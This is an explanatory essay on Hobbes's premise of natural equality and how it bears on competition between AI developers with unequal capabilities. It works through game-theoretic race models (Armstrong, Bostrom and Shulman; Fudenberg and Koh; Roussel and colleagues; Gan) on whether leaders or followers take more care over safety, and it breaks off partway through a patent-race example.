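# Hobbes's premise of natural equality and competition between unequal AI developers

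## Natural equality in Hobbes and its role in the argument for war

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War and argued that people need a government strong enough to keep them at peace. He began from what he called the state of nature, in which people have no common power over them to settle their disputes and enforce the settlement. He thought such people end up at war with one another, partly because they are roughly equal, in the sense that nobody is so strong that the others could not kill him.

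The companies and countries that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) resemble people in Hobbes's state of nature in that no authority can hold them all to an agreement about how fast or how carefully to proceed. But some of them may be far ahead of the rest, and if Hobbes's argument needs equality, it is unclear how much of it applies to them. That depends on what he meant by equality and which steps of the argument require it.

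### The premise

Hobbes opens chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) by granting that some people are visibly stronger or quicker-minded than others. But he claims that no one can rely on such advantages, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". The weak can do this without winning a fair fight, either by "secret machination", which would cover poison or an ambush, or by "confederacy", in which people who face the same danger join forces. Equality here therefore means mutual vulnerability, and it is compatible with large differences in almost everything else.

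Hobbes had already given a shorter version of the argument in *De Cive*, published in Latin in 1642 and in English in 1651. Human bodies are brittle, he argues, and when a body perishes, its strength and wisdom perish too. Killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another. People who can do equal things to each other are equals, and since anyone can kill anyone, all are equal. Hobbes is measuring people by the worst they can do to each other, which makes the premise harder to refute than it looks. Even if one party is much stronger, a critic would have to show that no plot or coalition could kill it.

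Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* for equality of mind is stranger than his argument for equality of body. He says that prudence is only experience, which people gain equally in equal time if they apply themselves equally. He adds, probably half in jest, that nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than most, and that there is no better sign of an equal division than every man being content with his share. He first excludes science from the comparison because very few people have it, and only in a few things. This exclusion matters little in a village without a government, but among organisations whose whole advantage is scientific, it leaves out the most important difference.

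### From equality to war

Hobbes argues that equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, neither gives way, because each thinks his chance is about as good as the other's. They become enemies and try to destroy or subdue each other, mainly to stay alive and sometimes for enjoyment.

Rivals then distrust each other, which Hobbes calls diffidence. Someone who plants a field or builds a good house has to expect that others will join forces to take what he has grown or built, and perhaps his liberty or his life. The attackers then face the same danger from the next group.

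Distrust in turn makes it reasonable to strike first. Hobbes calls this anticipation, by which he means mastering other people, by force or trickery, before they can become a threat. A person need not be greedy or cruel to do it. In the preface to *De Cive*, Hobbes argues that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, nobody could tell them apart, so even the most honest people would have to suspect and anticipate others. *Leviathan* adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it beyond what their safety requires, so those who would happily have lived within modest bounds cannot hold out for long by defence alone.

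The result is what Hobbes calls war, a known readiness to fight that lasts as long as nobody has any assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

Hobbes limits anticipation, since a person masters others only until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". Among equals, nobody reaches that point. Hobbes says in *De Cive* that war between equals "cannot be ended by Victory", because even the conqueror remains in so much danger that it would be a miracle if he died of old age.

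If one party is far stronger than the rest, though, the limit comes within reach, and readers can take it in opposite ways. A party that looks around and finds nobody able to hurt it has arrived already, and fear gives it no reason to attack. A party that has almost arrived is in a different position. A little more effort would buy complete safety, while a rival left alone may grow. (Hobbes himself, in a passage on irresistible power, advises a victor to take security from the weak while they are still weak.)

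The words "see" and "endanger" are both important in this clause. "See" makes the test a judgement about other people's power, and a party that misjudges that power will stop too early or never stop. "Endanger" is different from "overtake", because one can be ahead of everybody and still be in danger from them.

### Security, hope and rank

Hobbes draws three conclusions from equality: nobody is secure on his own strength, nobody has reason to give up hope of winning, and nobody can claim that nature has made him a ruler. Any one of these can be false without the others being false, and the argument for war fails at a different step in each case.

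A party that no plot or coalition could harm would have no defensive reason to strike first. The weaker parties would still have all their reasons for fear, including fear of each other. The strong party could still attack for gain or reputation, which Hobbes lists alongside diffidence (distrust) as causes of quarrel, because neither motive depends on fear. Violence may well continue, but it would no longer be a war of all against all, and victory could end it.

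Without hope, the argument for war fails at an earlier step, because people who know they cannot win defer or keep out of the way instead of becoming rivals. But hope depends on what people believe about their chances, and Hobbes thought that most people overrate themselves. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, gives three reasons why inequalities produce no stable hierarchy in Hobbes's account: the strong remain highly vulnerable to the weak, a person who is weaker in one respect may be stronger in another, and few if any people consider themselves essentially inferior. The third could keep a rivalry going long after one side had lost any real chance of winning. Mistaken confidence can also start a war. In *De Cive*, the violent man has a false opinion of his own strength, and the temperate man, who rates himself correctly, fights because he has to defend himself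 against the violent one.

Hobbes's conclusion about rank is the sturdiest, because it holds even if people are not in fact equal by nature. Aristotle had held that some people are naturally fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes answers in the third chapter of *De Cive* that almost nobody is so dull as to prefer another's rule to his own, and that when the wiser and the stronger fight, greater wisdom does not determine who wins. He adds that even if people are unequal by nature, they will still fight for dominion, so peace requires that they be "esteemed as equall".

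A competitor might be too far behind to win but still able to ruin the winner. The weaker party then has no hope of winning, but the stronger party remains insecure. Another competitor might be harmless to the leader but convinced that it can catch up. The terms "equal" and "unequal" don't distinguish these two situations, which call for different predictions.

### A fact about bodies, or something to acknowledge

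Scholars disagree about what kind of claim natural equality is. The plain reading takes it as a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists it among his descriptive assumptions: people are similar enough in body and mind that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the others. Hoekstra adds that Hobbes argues from premises that are true generally but not universally, so a few exceptional people would not undermine his argument.

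Izukura's *Hobbes on Human Equality*, a paper in Japanese, rejects the plain reading because people obviously differ and nothing in nature fixes how large a difference must be to count. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes argued from the ease of killing that people "ought to admit" equality among themselves, and Izukura thinks he meant this all along. On this account, the state of nature is a thought experiment. Hobbes asks readers to picture themselves in a war of all against all so that they will notice an equality of weakness, which ordinary life hides because people spend so much effort on being better than their neighbours. This reading helps explain why Hobbes treats natural equality as a cause of war but the recognition of equality as a condition of peace.

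Izukura also explains why inequality fades in Hobbes's imagined war. Most of what Hobbes counts as a person's power is other people's power, put at his disposal through riches, friends, office or a reputation that draws followers. In a war of all against all, nobody lends anyone their power, so each person is left with only his own frail body. If that is right, Hobbes arrives at equality partly by removing people's organisations. A company or a state cannot be reduced in this way, because it consists of people who lend each other their powers, and it keeps its staff, money and machines whether or not any authority stands above it. So there is less reason to expect rough equality between AI developers, or between countries, than between Hobbes's individuals.

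Izukura's interpretation fits *The Elements of Law* and the third chapter of *De Cive* well, but it fits the first chapter of *De Cive* less well. There Hobbes says that people fear one another partly because they are naturally equal. This fear comes from a neighbour's ability to kill, not from a duty to acknowledge that neighbour as an equal. The argument for war therefore seems to need the factual claim that people are equal, while the duty to acknowledge equality belongs to the argument for peace, where it holds even if people are in fact unequal.

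Hobbes's political purpose supports keeping the two apart. His contemporary Robert Filmer defended kings by denying that people are naturally free and equal. Hobbes granted that they are, but argued, as Hoekstra puts it, that freedom and equality make people in that condition wretched. His aim was to persuade people to keep the government they have. For this argument, he needed equality to have real effects on how people behave.

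### Games and equilibria

Much of the modern literature restates the argument as a game, which consists of a set of players, the options open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The payoffs in the table are from Schaefer and Sohn (2021), *Unravelling into war*. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

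| | B holds back | B attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back and 3 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by attacking. So whatever B does, A does better by attacking, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is that both attack and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the philosophers John Rawls and David Gauthier interpreted Hobbes's state of nature as an example of it.

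The philosopher Michael Moehler prefers an assurance game, in which a player would rather have peace than exploit a peaceful neighbour. Lowering the 3 in the table to 1.5 produces such a game. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but mutual restraint is now one too, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other.

One objection to the prisoner's dilemma is that people who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, since each can punish the other's last betrayal. Hoekstra doubts that this would help Hobbes's people much, because such cooperation has to start with encounters where a mistake does little harm, and in the state of nature the first mistake may be fatal.

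Both games are symmetric, so swapping the two players changes nothing. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes's people are not alike. Some are modest and some want to dominate, and most of the modest ones attack only because they cannot tell whom they are facing. In their model, each person has a modesty score, α. A modest person's satisfaction is the payoff from the table minus α times the difference between the two players' payoffs. Attacking someone who holds back then yields 3 − 3α, while holding back too yields 2, so anyone whose α is below 1/3 attacks whatever the other does. Everyone else holds back only if sufficiently confident that the other will. The required probability falls as modesty rises, from 1 at α = 1/3 to two thirds at α = 1.

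If the population is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, universal restraint is an equilibrium, but a fragile one. It collapses if even a small share of people fall just below 1/3. People slightly above 1/3 hold back only if they are nearly certain that others will too, and since they no longer are, they attack. This lowers the odds that people above them will meet restraint, so they attack as well, and so on up the scale until war is the only equilibrium left. This can happen even if nobody enjoys conquest or meets an aggressor.

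The model represents diffidence well and shows how little bad will the argument requires. Its players differ in what they want but not in strength, and every pair faces the same table of resources. That suits a reconstruction of Hobbes, who believed in natural equality, but differences in power would change the table itself.

Suppose A would win most fights. Using invented numbers, mutual attack now gives A 2.5 and B −1, and the other payoffs stay the same. A still attacks whatever B does. When attacked, B gets 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting, so it yields. In the new equilibrium, A attacks and B submits, which is conquest rather than war. A also lacks the motive for peace that Hobbes gave to everyone, because even open war gives A 2.5, while peace gives it 2. Other numbers would give other results. For example, if B could make a fight ruinous for A, A might prefer to leave B alone.

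### Leaders and followers

Here, the leader is the company or country ahead in AI capability, and the follower is one behind it. The capability gap is the distance between them. Theorists model it in abstract units, while people who track real systems measure it in points on standard tests or in months. A gap in capability is not necessarily an equal gap in the power to hurt or to resist, and several of the disagreements depend on this distinction.

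There are four main views of what a large gap does, and each takes up a different part of Hobbes's argument.

- The leader takes more care. It has little to fear from those behind it, so it can afford to slow down for safety, much like a party that sees no power great enough to endanger it.
- The follower gambles. Its hope has shrunk without disappearing, and it cuts corners because a careful race is one it expects to lose.
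- The leader presses for dominance. Complete security is close, the lead may not last, and anticipation has never been so cheap.
- The weaker side can still threaten the stronger. Secret machination and confederacy remain open to it, in the form of sabotage, theft or alliance, and on this view the parties are still equal in the sense that mattered to Hobbes.

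## The view that a leader with a large lead will take more care

A developer that no rival can soon overtake is close to the point where Hobbes thought anticipation should stop. It can test its systems for longer, devote more staff and computing power to safety, and still finish ahead. On this view, close races are the dangerous ones, and a large capability gap is good for everyone, including the developers who are behind.

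Some plans for managing AI risk depend on leaders using their leads in this way. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they need. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and would give developers ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on whatever lead one company has, between two and nine months. The company spends that time on preventing misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

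Whether a leader with a large lead would take more care depends on why it was hurrying. A large lead removes the reason to hurry if the leader was afraid that a rival would overtake it, but not if it was hurrying because being further ahead is more profitable. Two formal models differ on this point and reach nearly opposite conclusions about large leads.

### A race in which the lead pays for safety

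Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were the first to state the idea precisely, in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because the other teams never finish.

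A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here e stands for enmity, the model's term for the winner's advantage. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates these payoffs as expected values. If the winner's safety level is s, the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

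The leader's choice is easy to derive from this if the teams know one another's capabilities (hidden capabilities change the result). Suppose that the leader is ahead by a gap D and has chosen a safety level s. The follower can win only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, so its own safety level has to be just below s − D. Winning is then worth almost s − D to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It undercuts the leader whenever

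s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

So if the leader picks a safety level above D/e, the follower will undercut it. At exactly D/e, the follower has nothing to gain by undercutting. To win, it would have to go down to (1 − e) times the leader's safety level, and it can expect the same amount by losing. The leader has no reason to go below D/e either, since it is already winning and extra risk would only hurt it. In equilibrium, therefore, the leader's safety level is D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e. (This assumes that the leader wins ties.)

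Suppose e = 0.5 and the gap is 0.1. If the leader started at total safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.9 and get almost 0.9, rather than the 0.5 it gets by losing. The leader would then reduce its own precautions to get back in front, the follower would reduce its precautions further, and so on until the leader was at 0.2. The follower would then have to go below 0.1 to win, but losing already gives it 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the reductions would stop.

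| Gap | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

The leader wins in every row. With a gap of 0.1, it wins a race that ends in disaster four times out of five, and it can't do better by being more careful, because the follower would then take the prize at an even lower safety level. A larger gap makes undercutting more dangerous for the follower, which allows the leader to take precautions. Up to a gap of 0.5, the leader uses its entire lead for these precautions. With a gap of 0.4, it gives up 0.8 for safety while the follower gives up 0.4, so their final scores are equal.

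The gap in this model is relative to how much speed a team can gain by cutting corners. If skipping safety work makes a team much faster, a leader with far better researchers may still have only a small gap by this measure.

The effect of a gap on safety also depends on the winner's advantage. At e = 1, a gap of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4, half of what it gives at e = 0.5. Bova and colleagues use this to argue for a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If they pledge half, and each developer values the donations as highly as its own profits, their formula cuts the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, and a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Agreements to share the prize can therefore raise safety just as a larger lead would.

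Adding competitors raises the risk, even if no team is more reckless by temperament, because the best team is less likely to have a large lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of about 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

The follower gets a payoff of 0.1 when it is close behind and 0.4 when it is far behind, so it would benefit from giving up some of its capability. It is hard to imagine a real developer doing this. The result comes from treating the gap as fixed. The teams choose their precautions once, and none of them can invest in widening or narrowing the lead.

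### When speed has a value of its own

In this model, a developer that is far enough ahead to be sure of winning chooses total safety. The prize is the same whether it comes early or late, so the developer gains nothing by hurrying. But a real developer or country might want the benefits of AI sooner even if it had no rivals.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds this motive. Two teams choose how intensively to use AI. In the numerical example, each unit of use adds 10% to growth and about 1% to the risk of catastrophe. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare and faced no competition would use 40 units, giving a survival probability of about 67%. If the loser of the race gets 30% less to consume than the winner, a leader with a gap of at least 3.6 can also choose 40 units without tempting the follower to race. With half that gap, the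 leader has to use 139 units to keep the follower out, and the survival probability falls to about 25%.

The leader can deter the follower by taking more risk because more AI use makes both teams richer, and rich people care less about extra consumption than about staying alive. At 139 units, the follower is so well off as a loser that winning is no longer worth the extra danger. In a second model in the same thesis, teams can invest in either capability or safety, and either kind of investment by the leader helps to deter the follower, so a leader that wants security doesn't have to invest in safety to get it.

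A larger gap still makes the leader more careful in Currie's example, although the effect on welfare is slight when the gap is very small. The 67% figure is more worrying, because it means that even a leader that nobody can challenge, and that is free to take as much care as it likes, runs a one-in-three risk of catastrophe in this example. Security removes the pressure to take more risk than the leader wants to, but it doesn't change how much risk the leader wants to take.

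*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant areas. Each state must either pause completely or race, so it cannot adjust its level of precaution, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe can also harm a state more than a safe win would benefit it, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model only eliminates the value of the prize.

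Here too, racing is most tempting for states that are nearly level. A frontrunner "may pause from a position of strength", at least if it fears catastrophe enough, though the state behind it may still race. But Roussel and colleagues note that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence might encourage a confident frontrunner to race. If the frontrunner worries little about catastrophe, a large lead makes racing look likely to succeed.

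### Pacing along a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, consider a race with no finishing line. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just urged developers to do.

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and in the main examples the rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, rises in proportion to the firm's distance above the threshold.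 A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm above the threshold pauses, its existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α is larger than β. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, α = 2 and β = 1. A rise of 0.1 in a firm's own capability then raises its profit by about 22%, and the same rise in its rival's capability lowers its profit by about 10%. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 11% more. Unlike in the 2013 model, where a lead is useful only for winning, a lead here earns money for as long as it lasts, and a larger lead earns more.

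Fudenberg and Koh then compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. The pacing profile depends on where the firms stand:

- Firms that are level race up to the threshold if they are below it, and then pace, which means moving exactly as fast as the threshold does. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race.
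- A firm that is behind always races until it catches up. This creates no danger as long as it stays behind, since the hazard depends only on the more capable firm.
- The leader knows that the follower will race, and it decides when to stop. It races until it reaches some chosen distance above the threshold and then waits for either the threshold or the follower to catch up. It may choose to slow down at once, or never.

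Whether each pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. The actual hazard of disaster grows as the firms race ahead, and the effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Fudenberg and Koh compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If g = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1.

The lower cutoff, 0.5, comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. If both race, each gains capability at speed 1 instead of 0.5, and the growth rate of its profit is higher by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, this extra growth outweighs the added danger. Racing is then an equilibrium, while firms that start level cannot sustain restraint as an equilibrium.

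The upper cutoff applies when the leader slows down alone and its rival races regardless. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so the leader compares the danger only with the growth it would give up from its own capability, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the effective hazard is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even for a firm that does it alone, so the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile no longer is.

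Between 0.5 and 1, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria. The situation resembles the assurance game that Moehler proposed for Hobbes's state of nature. Two evenly matched firms on the threshold would both prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, but neither can bring it about alone.

In an example, Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard at 0.9 and start the leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Racing from the start would have given the leader 0.3448 for each unit of its initial rate of profit. Slowing gives it 0.3396 if the follower then goes on racing, or about 0.370, by their formula, if the follower also begins to pace.

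So the leader loses about 1.5% by slowing down if the follower keeps racing, and gains about 7% if the follower slows down too. On these numbers, the leader should slow down even if it thinks the chance of the follower joining in is only one in five, provided it can see immediately what the follower does. That makes the leader's restraint look less fragile than the existence of a racing equilibrium suggests, at least when the lead is this small.

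Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard, and firms that care more about future profits all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold moves almost as fast as the firms can. If firms can respond to each other's past behaviour, two level firms may also keep to the threshold because each expects the other to race forever after any departure. The threat to race forever is credible only if racing is the best response to racing, which Fudenberg and Koh guarantee by putting a ceiling on the hazard.

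### What a larger lead does

In the 2013 model, increasing the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the same example, the leader takes less care as its lead grows, even though a firm that is further ahead has more room to slow down.

| Leader's lead | Slowing at once, if the follower later paces | Racing forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
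| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 |

Slowing down at once is better than racing forever only while the lead is below about 0.29, a figure in abstract units that can't be converted to months. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that the follower will pace after it has caught up.

The reason is that the leader has to give up its lead before it gets anything in return. Until the follower catches up, the leader is slowing down alone, which is not worthwhile at an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader's reward is joint restraint, which begins only when the two firms are level. The larger the lead, the longer the leader has to wait, and in the example a profit one unit of time away counts for only about 5% as much as a profit today. If the follower were so far behind that it never caught up, the leader would be slowing down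 alone forever, which is worth 0.333. If the firms were already level, slowing down would be worth 0.400.

Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version of this. If the leader should race, widening the gap never means that it should stop instead. Their phase diagram shows where the leader pauses and where it races, with the frontier's distance above the safety threshold on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis. At a given distance above the threshold, a larger gap can take the leader out of the pausing region but never into it.

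The diagram for a faster threshold, with g = 0.9, uses an effective hazard of about 0.2018, just above the upper cutoff of 0.2. Above that cutoff, a leader exactly on the threshold paces however large its lead is, because the danger alone is enough to make slowing worthwhile. A large lead therefore does not always make the leader reckless, but it does not make the leader more careful than a small lead would at any level of hazard.

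The leader's distance from safety also matters, separately from the size of its lead. A leader far above the safety threshold would have to pause for a long time before it was safe, losing growth and remaining exposed to disaster throughout, so it prefers to keep racing and hold its lead despite the risk. A leader closer to the threshold sometimes does best by racing a little further before it pauses. A leader that has run far ahead of safety research therefore has less reason to slow down than one that has just reached the threshold, even though it is in more danger.

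The two models therefore disagree about what restrains a leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead can take precautions without losing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger itself restrains the leader, and at moderate levels of danger, so does the prospect of soon being level with a rival that will also hold back. Equality therefore encourages restraint at those levels, whereas Hobbes thought it helped to cause war. This is possible because Fudenberg and Koh's firms, unlike Hobbes's people, cannot attack each other and fear a disaster that would ruin them both.

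This leader is also driven by gain rather than fear. Under the pacing profile, the follower never overtakes it, so by slowing down the leader would lose only the extra profit from being ahead. A large lead doesn't reduce its desire for gain, so the case for a careful leader is strongest where a narrow win is as good as a wide one, as it might be in a race for a single breakthrough. The case is weaker for a company whose monthly earnings grow with its products' lead.

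### When only the leader takes care

Both models generously assume that the follower's systems are harmless as long as it stays behind. If that is wrong, even a very careful leader removes only some of the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops this assumption. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe that starts at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Gan examines how long they take to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario where full-speed development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, racing labs take 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

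When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. The rivals still gain from arriving earlier, and each counts only its own share of the harm its speed may cause. Gan's labs all start level, so the calculation does not show how a large lead would change their behaviour. A leader with a large lead might finish before its rivals had built anything very dangerous, but slowing down would give them more time to do so.

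## The view that a follower will take greater risks

Theorists of contests have long argued that a competitor that will lose if it plays carefully should take risks the leader would refuse. Hobbes thought that rivals fight partly because each has about the same hope of winning, which might suggest that a follower, having less hope than the leader, would compete less. If the theorists are right, however, a large capability gap could make the leader safer and the follower more dangerous.

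### Why being behind can reward risk

Suppose a follower is 10 points behind with one move left, and only first place has any value. It can take a sure gain of 1 point, or a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 12 points and an 80% chance of gaining nothing. If the leader's score doesn't change, the follower loses by 9 points if it takes the sure gain. The gamble gives it a 20% chance of winning by 2 points, so it should gamble.

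This gamble also gains more points on average (2.4 rather than 1), but the average doesn't matter here. If a failed gamble set the follower back 50 points, gambling would lose it about 38 points on average, and it should still gamble because losing by 60 points is no worse than losing by 9.

Whether a follower should gamble depends on the size of the gap. A follower that is half a point behind should take the sure gain, which guarantees a win. One that is 15 points behind can't win with either move and might as well drop out. The gamble is worth taking only when the gap is between 1 and 12 points, because the sure gain is then too small to win but the gamble could be enough.

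The value of second place matters too. Suppose every point is worth something in itself, first place adds a bonus, and a failed gamble loses the follower 3 points. The gamble then gains no points on average, so a follower who takes it gives up a sure point for a 20% chance of the bonus. This is worthwhile only if the bonus is worth more than 5 points.

The leader may also take risks. If both competitors pursue the same uncertain research idea, the leader gains whenever the follower does, and the gap never closes. The follower therefore needs an idea that can succeed when the leader's fails. Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000) shows that a follower may choose a less promising path because it differs from the leader's. The follower then makes less progress on average, and the leader tends to pull further ahead.

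Several formal results support the intuition that a follower will take greater risks. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race picks a safe technology and the laggard picks a risky one, because the laggard has "nothing to lose". Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, isolate the effect by letting players change how variable their progress is but not its average. Patient players choose safety when they are far enough ahead and risk when they are far enough behind. The game has no finishing line, and players earn more at each moment the further ahead they are. These earnings have fixed limits, so a player near the bottom has little more to lose.

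In all of this work, a failed gamble hurts the gambler and perhaps helps its rival. But a developer that skips safety work may cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself, so even a follower has something to lose. This is why the follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model stops undercutting the leader once the leader's safety level is as low as D/e. A follower's willingness to risk a shared disaster therefore depends on how much worse the disaster would be than coming second.

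### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Even when a disaster would be much worse than defeat, the follower may still race in Roussel and colleagues' model of two states that either pause or race. They set the risk from racing at 15% after reading surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%, to cover a wider class of catastrophes. Four other quantities determine what the states do:

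- The capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and economic size. It is 0 when the states are level and has no upper limit.
- The winner's advantage, W, plays the part of enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so losing safely is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is what each state loses in a catastrophe. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.
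- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When σ is close to 0, the more capable state almost always wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, the effect is the same as moving the gap by 0.15 in its favour.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. Trust is an assurance game, in which the states may either both pause or both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake a careful rival.

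With a gap of 0.3, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 2, the formulas in their appendix give the follower a 4.7% chance of winning if both states pause. If the follower races while the leader pauses, the gap is effectively halved and the follower's chance rises to 18.2%. Because of the risk of catastrophe, winning this way is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55. The follower therefore expects 0.182 × 0.55 = 0.10 from racing and about 0.05 from pausing. The table gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

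| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader pauses** | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.10 |
| **Leader races** | 0.54, −0.29 | 0.51, −0.26 |

Whatever the other does, the leader does better by pausing and the follower does better by racing, so the only equilibrium is Subversion. A catastrophe happens if the follower wins and its system then fails, which has a probability of 0.182 × 0.15, or 2.7%. If the leader raced too, the probability would be 15%, so the leader's pause removes most of the danger even though the follower takes advantage of it.

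The same formulas show what happens at other gaps, with everything else unchanged.

| Gap | World | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Trust | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race |
| 0.1 | Preemption | 15% |
| 0.2 | Subversion | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | Subversion | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | Subversion | 0.4% |

With these numbers, the follower races whenever the gap exceeds about 0.03. The worst case is a small gap, where the follower's racing threatens the leader enough to make it race too. At large gaps the follower is just as reckless, but this rarely matters because the follower rarely wins.

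This last result depends on the strong assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. A follower with almost no chance of winning can therefore race at almost no risk to itself or anyone else. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state might keep building its own superintelligence after losing, which would add to the risk and change both states' choices.

The follower can also be dissuaded fairly easily in this example. At a gap of 0.3, it would pause if C were above 3.9. It would also pause at C = 2 if the winner's advantage were 0.5 rather than 1, because second place would then be worth too much to risk. Doubling σ to 0.2 would be just enough to make it pause, since cutting corners improves the odds less when luck plays a larger part. But both states have the same C in the model, and a follower that thought catastrophe less bad than the leader did would be harder to dissuade.

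### When a follower gives up

Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s found that followers often quit. Firms in these races pay for research as they go, and the first to make the discovery gets most or all of the reward.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a tiny head start can be enough to drive a rival out. In its first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and the patent is valuable enough to support one firm's research but not two. If both firms continue, the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The follower would then have to quit and would have wasted its money. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

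The follower stays in the race only if it can leapfrog the leader, which means becoming the favourite itself. It might reach the next stage of research first through a lucky breakthrough. Or it might speed up its work before the leader notices, because firms learn about each other's efforts only after a delay.

In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of this delay, firms advance one step at a low cost or two steps at a high cost, and each chooses before it sees the other's move. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 2, two steps cost 6, and the leader needs one more step. If both firms reach the end together, the one that has gone further wins. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance.

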